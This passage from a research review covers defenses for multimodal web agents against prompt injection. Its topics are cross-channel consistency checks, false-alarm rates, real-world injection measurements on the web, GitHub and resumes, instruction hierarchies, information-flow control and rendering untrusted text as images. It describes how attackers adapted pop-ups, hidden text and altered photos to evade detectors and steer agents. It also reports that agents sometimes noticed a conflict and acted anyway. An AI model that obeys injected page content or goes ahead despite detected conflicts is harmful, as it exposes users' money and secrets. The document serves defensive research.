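Zhang, Zhong and colleagues also retrained the larger version of WARD on their attack pages, and attack success fell to zero for both agents. To measure false alarms, they replaced the pop-ups' instructions with legitimate notices and removed the harmful destinations. The retrained detector flagged 38.9% of these harmless pop-ups with the screenshot-only agent and 76.7% with the browser agent, up from 1.1% before retraining. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general more than to recognize harmful ones.

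The rates before retraining, 91.5% and 87.0%, are for the fixed pop-ups, so even the fall to zero doesn't show what would happen if the attacker adapted to the new detector.

### The cost of forging every channel

One reply is that having to make the channels agree makes an attack harder. *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, a paper on poisoned training data, offers some support. Its detector's AUC fell only from 0.987 to between 0.939 and 0.958 when attackers optimized their images to fit the false captions.

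*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a similar result for a detector that compares the outputs of different models on the same image. When the attacker put almost all the weight on making the outputs consistent, the detector's AUC was still 0.95.

In other cases, making the channels agree weakened the attack much more, or not at all. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that examines how images and texts in a training set relate to one another. Attackers tried to evade it by making their poisoned images fit better with the accompanying text. For two kinds of attack, this reduced success to below 10% even with the filter switched off. For a third kind, attackers varied the wording of the planted text. The filter then caught 12.67% of the poisoned examples instead of all of them. Without the filter, average attack success was 34%, compared with 26%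 for the original attack.

Making the channels agree takes extra effort when an attacker has to find pixel changes that work on several models at once. It takes none with visible text, which appears in both channels anyway. A seller can also lie easily, using a photo of a better kettle and a matching description.

### Channels outside the attacker's reach

Comparing channels is more useful when the attacker can't write to one of them. Zhang, Zheng and Yang name three such channels: the user's instruction, the browser's or operating system's record of where content came from, and lists of approved items stored outside the page. In their tests, 40% of attacks that relied on giving the agent a false belief got through when the system did not cross-check its channels. The full system took no unsafe action in 200 end-to-end tasks.

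The individual checks also had to be hard to fool. In tests that attacked the verifiers directly, 15% of attempts got through at first. After the researchers added four protections, none of 1,700 did. One of them compares the accessibility tree with the DOM. Removing a protection let up to 100% of some kinds of attack through again, so cross-checking did not make up for weak verifiers.

How much this reply helps depends on who the attacker is. A reviewer who writes that the kettle costs $19 cannot change the shop's price field, so comparing the two could expose the lie. A marketplace seller usually can't change buyers' photos or another shop's listing, so the agent could check the seller's claims against them. If the attacker owns the site, the agent has to look outside it for independent evidence.

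The sources that are hardest to forge also cover only some claims. The browser's record can show where a button leads, but not whether the kettle is blue. Knowing that a button leads to an unfamiliar site would help with AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups, though many legitimate login and download buttons also lead to unfamiliar sites.

### Stealth against success

The remaining reply is that attacks on FlowGuard become less successful as they become harder to detect, as Yeon and colleagues reported. Their explanation is specific to jailbreaks. A safety-trained model assigns little probability to a harmful answer, so the attack has to push the model's combined prediction away from what the text alone would produce. FlowGuard measures that shift, and an attacker who removes it makes the harmful answer unlikely again.

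An attacker on a web page often doesn't need such a shift. A model will normally click "Continue" or read out a price when asked, so the attack may not have to overcome any safety training. In AdaptiveVPI, revising the pop-ups to get past a defense raised attack success for all 21 combinations of agent and defense. Those defenses don't compare channels, so a trade-off might still appear with a defense that does. But Yeon and colleagues' argument gives little reason to expect a trade-off when the requested action looks ordinary.

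## How often honest inputs disagree, and what an alarm costs

Even when an attack leaves a mismatch, a consistency check has to detect it among many honest pages, some of which also contain mismatches. The check's usefulness therefore depends on how many of its warnings come from actual attacks.

### How many alarms are real

If π is the share of pages that are hostile, *d* is the share of hostile pages that the detector catches, and *f* is its false alarm rate, then

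share of alarms that are real = π*d* / [π*d* + (1 − π)*f*]

Suppose 1 page in 10,000 is hostile (a round number for illustration, not a measurement), and the detector catches 90% of hostile pages and flags 2.4% of harmless ones, the false alarm rate that FlowGuard achieved. For every 10,000 pages, it would raise an average of 0.9 real alarms and 240 false ones, so about 1 alarm in 270 would be real. Catching every hostile page would only improve this to 1 in 241, so any large improvement would have to come from lowering the false alarm rate.

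The table shows how the share of alarms that are real changes with the attack rate. The last column uses PhantomLint's false alarm rate on conference papers. Both columns assume a 90% detection rate.

| Hostile pages (assumed) | Real alarms, 2.4% false alarm rate | Real alarms, 0.092% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 27% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 99% |

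False alarms also add up over a task. If an agent opens a dozen honest pages to buy a kettle, and each has an independent 2.4% chance of a false alarm, about a quarter of such purchases will trigger at least one.

Whether to act on an alarm also depends on what the agent is about to do. Suppose that checking a flagged page takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time and always prevents the loss if the page is hostile. If 1 page in 10,000 is hostile, checking is worthwhile only if an attack would cost the user more than about $134. If 1 in 100 is hostile, the threshold is $1.82. An agent could therefore ignore a weak alarm while comparing kettles but act on the same alarm before entering a card number. It would have to keep a record of earlier alarms, because a hostile page may change the agent's plan long before the payment.

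### Injections on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. A review of the matches confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000. At that rate, the detector with a 2.4% false-alarm rate would be correct in about one of every 3,300 alarms.

The true rate is higher, because the search could miss unusual wording, other languages and pages behind a login, and it did not cover text inside images. But many of the injections it found were not attacks on an agent's user. Across this search and two further sources, the researchers confirmed 15,387 injections, some with more than one aim.

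| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Keep personal or copyrighted material from AI systems | 4,093 |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Override instructions for an unclear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Site operators themselves added about four-fifths of the injections in the crawl, so an alarm would often detect their attempts to deter scrapers.

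About 87% of the injections were invisible to people, but about half of the total were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page. Headers appear in neither the screenshot nor the structural view, so an agent that reads only those two channels would not receive these injections. The 87% figure is therefore weaker support for comparing the page's code with its screenshot than it seems.

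The injections also rarely worked. The researchers asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of them, in four formats, and the models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs. But summarizing a page is weak evidence of what an agent with a payment card would do.

The average rate may underestimate how often a shopping agent encounters injections. Injections were generally less common on popular sites, but rates were elevated on shopping and job sites, including some of the more popular ones. The number of malicious injections Google found also rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 (*AI threats in the wild*, 2026). If the overall rate rose by as much, about one in 2,500 alarms would be correct instead of one in 3,300.

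### Hidden text on GitHub and in resumes

A check that compares displayed and extracted text flags hidden text whether or not it contains an instruction. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million bug reports, proposed changes and comments on GitHub. After they filtered out markers left by known software, 4.9 million items (3.4%) still contained text that GitHub does not display. Only 43 of these were attacks, so a check that flagged all hidden text would be right about once in every 114,000 alarms.

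Most of the other hidden text was notes to people, text that someone had disabled but not deleted, and markers for software. In 1,519 items, projects used hidden text to coordinate their own AI agents.

Reading the hidden text helped, but most alarms were still false. Nakibly and Babo used two language models to look for attacks and removed text that came from the projects' own templates. Human reviewers confirmed 32 of the 1,019 remaining items that the models had labeled as attacks. They also found 11 attacks that the models had labeled as something else.

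Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in bug reports and similar issues, which outsiders can file and AI agents often sort, and 19 targeted projects run by six technology companies. An agent that sorts issues for one of those companies therefore faces a much higher risk than average.

Resumes are a better setting for an alarm, because many applicants have a reason to cheat. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 resumes from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and found hidden injections in about 1%. More than 90% of these injections added skills, experience or similar content rather than instructions. Once a program has extracted this text, it looks like any other resume text, so the main clue is that it was hidden.

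One of their detectors gives a vision-language model the rendered pages and the extracted text and asks what is missing from the pages. They estimate that 92.7% of its alarms were real, which implies a false alarm rate of about 0.07%. In many of the false alarms, the model reported that visible text was hidden. The check took 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents per resume.

Even when attacks are common, a poor detector can raise mostly false alarms. On a test set in which 1% of resumes had injections, the general-purpose detector DataSentinel caught 87% of them. But only 0.9% of its alarms were correct, slightly below the 1% that flagging every resume would have achieved.

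### Photos that do not match their captions

Photos and text often match only loosely, even when both are honest. News stories are a well-studied example. *MERIT* (2025), a system for detecting misinformation, allows for partial matches because journalists often illustrate stories with stock photos. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) distinguishes images that merely set a scene from those that seriously mislead readers about the event.

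A check for whether a photo shows what the text describes can flag harmless photos and pass misleading ones. *MMMMM* (2026), a taxonomy of misinformation, gives the example of a misleading post with a politician's official headshot. *MMMMM* does not count the photo as misleading because it only identifies the politician, but the check could flag it for not showing what the post describes. In another example, a post about a rally has a photo of a large crowd that was actually at a music festival three years earlier. The check could pass this photo because the crowd looks like one at a rally.

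The real shares vary by publication, but suppose that 30% of honest stories have a photo that does not show the event, and 1% of all stories have a misleading photo. If a check flagged all of these photos, only about 1 in 31 alarms would be for a misleading one. Shop pages have similar innocent mismatches, such as a kettle photographed with cups that are not included, or one photo for a model sold in four colors.

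Genuine photos in a false context are now the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle, according to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026). Early detectors looked for inconsistencies between the photo and its caption. Later ones also search the web for related images and text to check whether the photo comes from the claimed event. Only such outside evidence would reveal the problem with the festival photo.

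Some current work still looks for the conflict within the image and caption alone. *MiD-VLM* (2026) combines a representation of how the image relates to the caption with a separate one of the scene, and tries to identify the words responsible for a mismatch. This may catch a caption that describes the wrong action, but a photo often doesn't show when or where it was taken. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro detected altered captions at high rates, but that task was easier because those captions contradicted something visible in the photo.

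### What to do about a conflict

An agent that finds a conflict can look again, consult another channel, ask the user, continue with fewer permissions, or stop. Looking again usually takes the least effort. It can correct a misread price or a value that changed between two captures, but it does not help if the seller uploaded the wrong photo.

A second check can also make an alarm more credible. Suppose it has the same 90% detection and 2.4% false alarm rates as the first, with independent errors. If the agent acts only when both checks raise an alarm, the share of alarms that are real rises from 1 in 270 to about 1 in 8, while detection falls to 81%. Independent errors are difficult to achieve, since the same innocent mismatch may trigger both checks.

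In the resume study, alarms were more reliable when two different kinds of detector agreed. One compared pages with text. The other used font size, color and similar properties to find hidden text, then used a language model to judge whether it was manipulative. People reviewed 100 resumes that both detectors flagged, and all were real cases. Among the reviewed resumes that only one detector flagged, 48% were real cases for the first detector and 60% for the second.

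If two channels still conflict after a second look, an extra search of a source outside the seller's control, such as the manufacturer's website, may show which one is wrong.

Asking the user makes sense when the answer depends on what the user wants. If an item is described as blue but looks red in its photo, the user may not care about the color. But users cannot judge a conflict involving hidden text unless the agent shows them that text. A user who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms may also dismiss a real one.

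A false alarm disrupts the agent's work less if the agent continues with fewer permissions, because it can still finish the harmless parts of its task. A shopping agent could keep comparing kettles but be unable to pay or log in. On GitHub, 19 of the 43 attacks tried to steal secrets such as access tokens, and an agent without access to those secrets could not reveal them. Another eight tried to change the agent's verdict, such as whether an issue passed a check, and removing access to secrets would not prevent that.

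An agent can also discard the suspicious content and carry on. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five models, and one small model carried out 19% of them. None succeeded after the researchers removed hidden comments from the input, as expected, because they had counted only attacks in such comments. Removing the comments would also disable the markers that projects use to coordinate their own agents.

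Stopping when an alarm is raised gives the most protection if the alarm is real, but wastes the most work if it is false. Attackers can also exploit it. For example, a rival seller could plant a contradiction in a review to make agents abandon the page.

### Agents that stop when a task makes no sense

Current agents rarely stop on a conflict unless told to look for one. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* with instructions that ordinary users might give by mistake. Some contradicted themselves, such as a request to save a file by clicking the delete button. Others conflicted with the screenshot, such as a request to click a red button when all the buttons were blue. The correct response was to stop and report that the task could not be done.

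The researchers first tried a prompt that told agents to check whether the instruction made sense. They then developed ConflictGuard, which combines such a prompt with changes to the model's internal activations. ConflictGuard looks for patterns that distinguished impossible instructions from possible ones in a set of examples. When it finds one, it pushes the model toward stopping by adding a vector to the activations. It does not retrain the model, but it needs access to the model's internals, so the researchers could not use it with GPT-5 or Claude.

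| Model and method | Ordinary tasks completed | Stopped when the instruction contradicted itself | Stopped when the instruction conflicted with the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 with prompt | 76.2% | 50.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with prompt | 67.2% | 58.5% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with prompt | 76.6% | 47.0% | 36.6% |
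| Qwen3-VL-32B with ConflictGuard | 76.4% | 84.2% | 71.4% |

Across the five open models that used ConflictGuard, the average success rate on conflicts rose from 6.9% to 58.6%, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 75.8% to 73.2%. The method intervenes only when it detects a conflict. When the researchers instead applied the push toward stopping to every input, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success on ordinary tasks fell from 76.8% to 29.2%.

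These tests mostly covered single steps. In a small test of longer tasks, where the conflict became apparent only after several steps, Qwen3-VL-8B handled 2% of 50 conflicts correctly on its own, 12% with the prompt and 36% with ConflictGuard.

The loss on ordinary tasks looks small partly because nearly half of the test instructions contained conflicts. Based on the five models' average results, ConflictGuard increases the total number of correct responses only if more than about 5% of instructions are impossible. For Qwen3-VL-32B, which lost only one percentage point on ordinary tasks, the break-even point is about 1.4%. This count treats every error as equally serious, although deleting the wrong file can do far more harm than refusing to save one.

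The conflicts also came from honest mistakes in the user's instructions, not from deceptive content on a page. Huang and colleagues found that agents sometimes mentioned a conflict in their reasoning and then acted anyway. ConflictGuard reduces that failure, but its results do not show whether it would stop an agent when a seller's description contradicts the photo.

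## The case for trusting content by its origin

An agent can decide in advance what each piece of content may influence, based on who wrote it. This limits the damage a page can do even if the agent detects no conflict.

On a marketplace, the same seller writes a kettle's description and uploads its photo. If the two match, the seller has been consistent, but the user still doesn't know the seller. An agent that trusts content by its origin may therefore use the description as information about the kettle but may not follow instructions in it, however well the photo supports the description.

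*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record where their information came from, concludes that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone". The pop-ups in AdaptiveVPI, for example, looked ordinary, so detectors that searched for malicious content mostly missed them. A limit on what any pop-up may cause the agent to do would not depend on recognizing the malicious ones.

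The strictest form of the rule, which *Flowsh* (2026) restates from earlier work, permits an action only if the model decides to take it based solely on trusted inputs. An agent that followed this literally could hardly buy anything from a marketplace, because its choice has to depend on sellers' descriptions of their goods. Practical systems differ mainly in how they relax the rule.

### Ranking instructions by source

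One approach is to train the model to give some sources more authority than others. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use OpenAI's ranking. System messages from the model's provider come first, followed by the application developer's instructions, the user's, and finally the output of tools, which includes web pages. The model works down the list and keeps a set of acceptable responses, *B*. If *C* is the set of responses that satisfy the next source's instructions, then

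new *B* = *B* ∩ *C* if the two sets overlap, and *B* otherwise

Ranking the user's instructions above a web page's protects the user only when the two conflict. If the user asks for a kettle under $50 and the page tells the agent to buy one for $300, no response satisfies both, so the agent ignores the page. But if the page tells the agent to choose the page's own $49 kettle over a better one at the same price, one purchase can satisfy both, and a literal reading of the rule lets the page decide which kettle the agent buys.

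Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret. For each task, an attacker model wrote, tested and revised a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. A short program then checked GPT-5-Mini's answer and rewarded the model for obeying the higher-ranked source. Other tasks penalized refusing harmless requests, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything.

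Across 16 benchmarks, average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models on similar tasks, with bounties for success. These attackers broke the original model in 36.2% of tasks and the trained model in 11.7%, or 7.1% when the trained model also checked its own output. On a fixed set of prompt injections against agents, the share resisted rose from 44% to 100%. The 100% figure probably overstates the protection, because an attacker model trained specifically against the finished model kept getting better at breaking it. The training also slightly reduced quality, lowering the model's win rate against an older model in ordinary chats from 71% to 66%.

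Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) found in *Seeing Through Conflicts* that training on text carries over only partly to images. They trained models on conflicts between a typed system instruction and a user request that was either typed or drawn as a picture. In one test, attacks that split a harmful request between text and image succeeded 27.0% of the time against Qwen3-VL-4B with a safety prompt, 11.2% after training on text alone, and 5.4% after training on both formats. On a web-agent benchmark, training on both formats reduced the attack success rate against the 8-billion-parameter version from 26% to 18%.

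In that study, the attacker is the user, and the system prompt tells the model to treat instructions in images as the user's own. A shopping agent should instead give any words in a seller's photo the same low rank as the rest of the seller's page, so the ranking has to depend on who supplied the image.

### Labeling content and tracking its influence

A trained model can still fail on a particular page, so other defenses enforce the rule in software outside the model. Information-flow control labels each piece of data and copies the label to whatever the system derives from that data. With the labels "trusted" and "untrusted", a result is trusted only if all its inputs are trusted.

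Tracking influence through a language model is difficult. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that models paraphrase and summarize untrusted text, and that the text can determine a later action even when none of its words are copied. A cautious system can instead treat everything the model has read as a possible influence on everything it does next.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this to browser agents. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators label the elements of their pages. For example, a shop would label its price trusted and its customer reviews untrusted. Before the model sees the page, the software replaces each untrusted review with a numbered placeholder. The agent can send the placeholder to a separate model without tools and get back another placeholder for the result. The agent can also reveal the review, but its whole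 context then becomes untrusted. After that, the software asks the user before the agent clicks or submits anything on a trusted site, where the user may have an account. A second set of labels restricts where the agent can send private data.

The researchers tested SPIDES with five models on 28 linked websites, using 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. To simulate the worst case, they replaced a model's next actions with the attacker's whenever a planted instruction reached it. No attack succeeded. With SPIDES, agents completed 67% to 86% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model, compared with 58% to 91% without a defense.

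SPIDES asked for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task. Its zero attack success rate depends on these approvals, because the evaluation used a simulated ideal user who could always tell a safe request from one an attacker had influenced. Real users will sometimes approve a request that an attacker has influenced.

Hiding untrusted text is not enough without tracking its influence. An earlier system, UCM, also hid the text but did not restrict what the agent did with the separate model's answers. It stopped every planted instruction, but between 43% and 63% of attacks that used false data succeeded, depending on the model. These percentages are rough because there were only six such attacks.

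Strict tracking can also prevent an agent from finishing a task. *APPA* (2026) observes that if labels can only become more restrictive, reading one untrusted page can block the remaining steps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a standard exception called endorsement, which lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose.

SPIDES works from the accessibility tree and does not read screenshots, which are harder to label because one image can contain content from many authors. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that treating the whole screen as untrusted would make the agent useless. It proposes labeling each region by whether anyone besides the site's operator can change its content. If the labeler mistakes a seller's text for the operator's, the text reaches the main model and the guarantee fails.

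### Checking actions against the user's task

A defense can also check whether each action fits what the user asked for. DeAction uses a model to judge this after the agent has read the page, but attackers who adapted their pages usually got past it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) introduces COBRA, which sets limits before the agent reads any untrusted content. It sets them for each branch of the agent's plan, such as which sites the agent may contact, and checks every request against them.

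*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) sets such limits for one action at a time. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The software first masks the review. A model that sees only the masked page then writes a short program that types the review's text into Description. A separate model reads the review and supplies the text. If the review contains an instruction to use the Title field instead, the text still goes into Description, because the program has already fixed the destination.

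The agent also uses the masked page to find the Description field. Choudhary and colleagues showed why this matters by attacking the agent from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. That agent fixes its plan in advance but looks for buttons on the unmasked screen. When the task was to upvote a forum post, planted content made the agent downvote a different post in four of five runs, although its plan had not changed.

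Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of 400 web tasks, averaged over three models and five runs each, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for the agent with the plan fixed in advance. Writing a new program for each action lets Secure-CUA adapt to pages it could not have predicted. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the unprotected agent, and its results varied widely. One model gained 20.4 points on one site, while another lost 13.4.

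None of these 6,000 runs included an attack. The security claim rests on a proof that assumes the system has labeled all attacker-controlled content as untrusted, and the researchers wrote the labeling rules by hand. Wu, Chen and colleagues provide some experimental support for the general approach. They found that filtering what web agents perceive and tying their plans to the user's goal helped against attacks from web pages.

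### Turning untrusted text into an image

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) separates sources much more simply. Its defense, Pictionary, converts untrusted text into an image before the model reads it and leaves user and developer instructions as text.

Trusting content by its origin works because models obey typed instructions more readily than instructions in images. Researchers gave six models two incompatible instructions, such as to reply "HELLO" or "GOODBYE", with one typed and the other in an image. The models followed nearly every instruction when it was the only one. When they received both, they followed the typed one 2 to 300 times as often as the one in the image, depending on the model. This is probably because developers mainly use text to train models to follow instructions, and use images mostly as content to describe.

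Pictionary gives the model only one version of the content, unlike a consistency check, and relies on a difference in how the model treats the two formats. It can therefore weaken a visible instruction, which a comparison would miss. The format also marks where the content came from, and an attacker who controls only text cannot forge that mark.

The researchers tested the defense with attacks from two automated methods and from seven experts, who spent 144 hours in total. They tried every attack on an agent doing banking tasks and counted a case as a success for the attacker if any of the attacks worked.

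| Model | Attack success, untrusted content as text | Attack success, untrusted content as image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The benefit ranges from very large to almost none, so a developer would have to measure it for each model. It was small for the two models that already resisted most attacks.

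The loss in accuracy depends on whether the task requires exact text. On customer-service tasks, success fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. On software repairs, it stayed at 65% for Kimi-K2.6 but fell from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 66% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One misread character can make a repair fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied 99.4% of words correctly from images of tool outputs, but only 92.7% of those containing a digit, an @ sign or the start of a web address. Prices and account numbers are therefore at particular risk of being misread. Using images also raised the cost of running the models by 26% to 55%.

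Pictionary doesn't protect agents that work from screenshots, because the untrusted content is already an image. Its advantage may also shrink as training changes. When the researchers trained three open models on harmless instructions in images, attacks delivered as images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Sansoterra and colleagues also train models on instructions in images, although half of their examples teach the model to prioritize a higher-ranked instruction. A developer combining the two defenses would need to check that this training doesn't weaken Pictionary's protection.

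### The 94% detection figure

Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI*, propose a framework that records the origin of both text and images. One component cleans incoming text, another cleans images, and a third checks the main model's output. A shared ledger stores each item's source, format and trust score. Syed and colleagues report 94% detection of multimodal prompt injections, compared with 66% for safety fine-tuning, 61% for filtering outputs and 52% for keyword filtering.

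The evidence for this figure is weak. The paper doesn't name the test set, list the attacks or give the number of examples. If the 94% came from 47 correct results out of 50, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 98%. The paper also calls the figure both an accuracy and a detection rate, but only accuracy would include harmless inputs. It gives no false alarm rate, and its 96% accuracy on harmless tasks is not a substitute, because an agent can finish a task after a false alarm. The paper includes no test with an adaptive attacker.

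The framework records the source of each piece of text, but it calculates the trust score from a classifier's estimate of whether the text looks like an injection. A calmly worded lie from a stranger could therefore get a high score. Because the framework is mainly a content filter, even a well-supported 94% would not be evidence for trusting content by its origin.

### When a permitted source lies

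Provenance can show that a photo came from the seller, but not whether the photo is accurate. Suppose the user wants a blue kettle, and a seller has altered a photo of a red one so that the agent's model identifies it as blue. The photo contains no instructions, so following only the user's instructions doesn't protect the model. A program like Secure-CUA's might check whether the kettle is blue and, if so, add it to the cart. The seller can't change the program, but the altered photo determines the result of the check. The purchase also stays within limits like COBRA's, because the user asked for a kettle from this shop.

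A system with SPIDES's approval rule would ask the user first, because the decision depends on untrusted data. Asking would help if the user looked at the photo and saw a red kettle, but not if the seller had uploaded an unaltered photo of a different, blue kettle.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* describes attacks like this as branch steering, in which false visual evidence leads the agent down a harmful path that its own plan allows. It proposes redundant checks, such as having a second model verify the first, so even a system that strictly separates trusted plans from untrusted data benefits from a consistency check. In this example, a second model or a buyer's photo might reveal the red color.

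Provenance can also help determine which pieces of evidence the checker should count separately. Suppose the seller's description and photo both indicate blue, while a buyer's photo shows red. If each contributes evidence of 2 in log-odds, with equal weights and no prior preference, adding them gives 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, or an 88% probability of blue. A checker with provenance data can count the description and the first photo once because they come from the same seller. The total is then 2 − 2 = 0, or even odds, and the agent has a reason to ask the user.

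This requires more detailed labels than most of these defenses use. SPIDES would give the seller's and the buyer's content the same untrusted label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labeling text by its web address as an option, but that would put both under the marketplace's address. The marketplace could tell the agent which account uploaded each photo. But a seller can pose as a buyer and post a photo from a second account, and two honest shops can copy the same wrong picture from a manufacturer. Different account names therefore don't prove that two pieces of evidence are independent.
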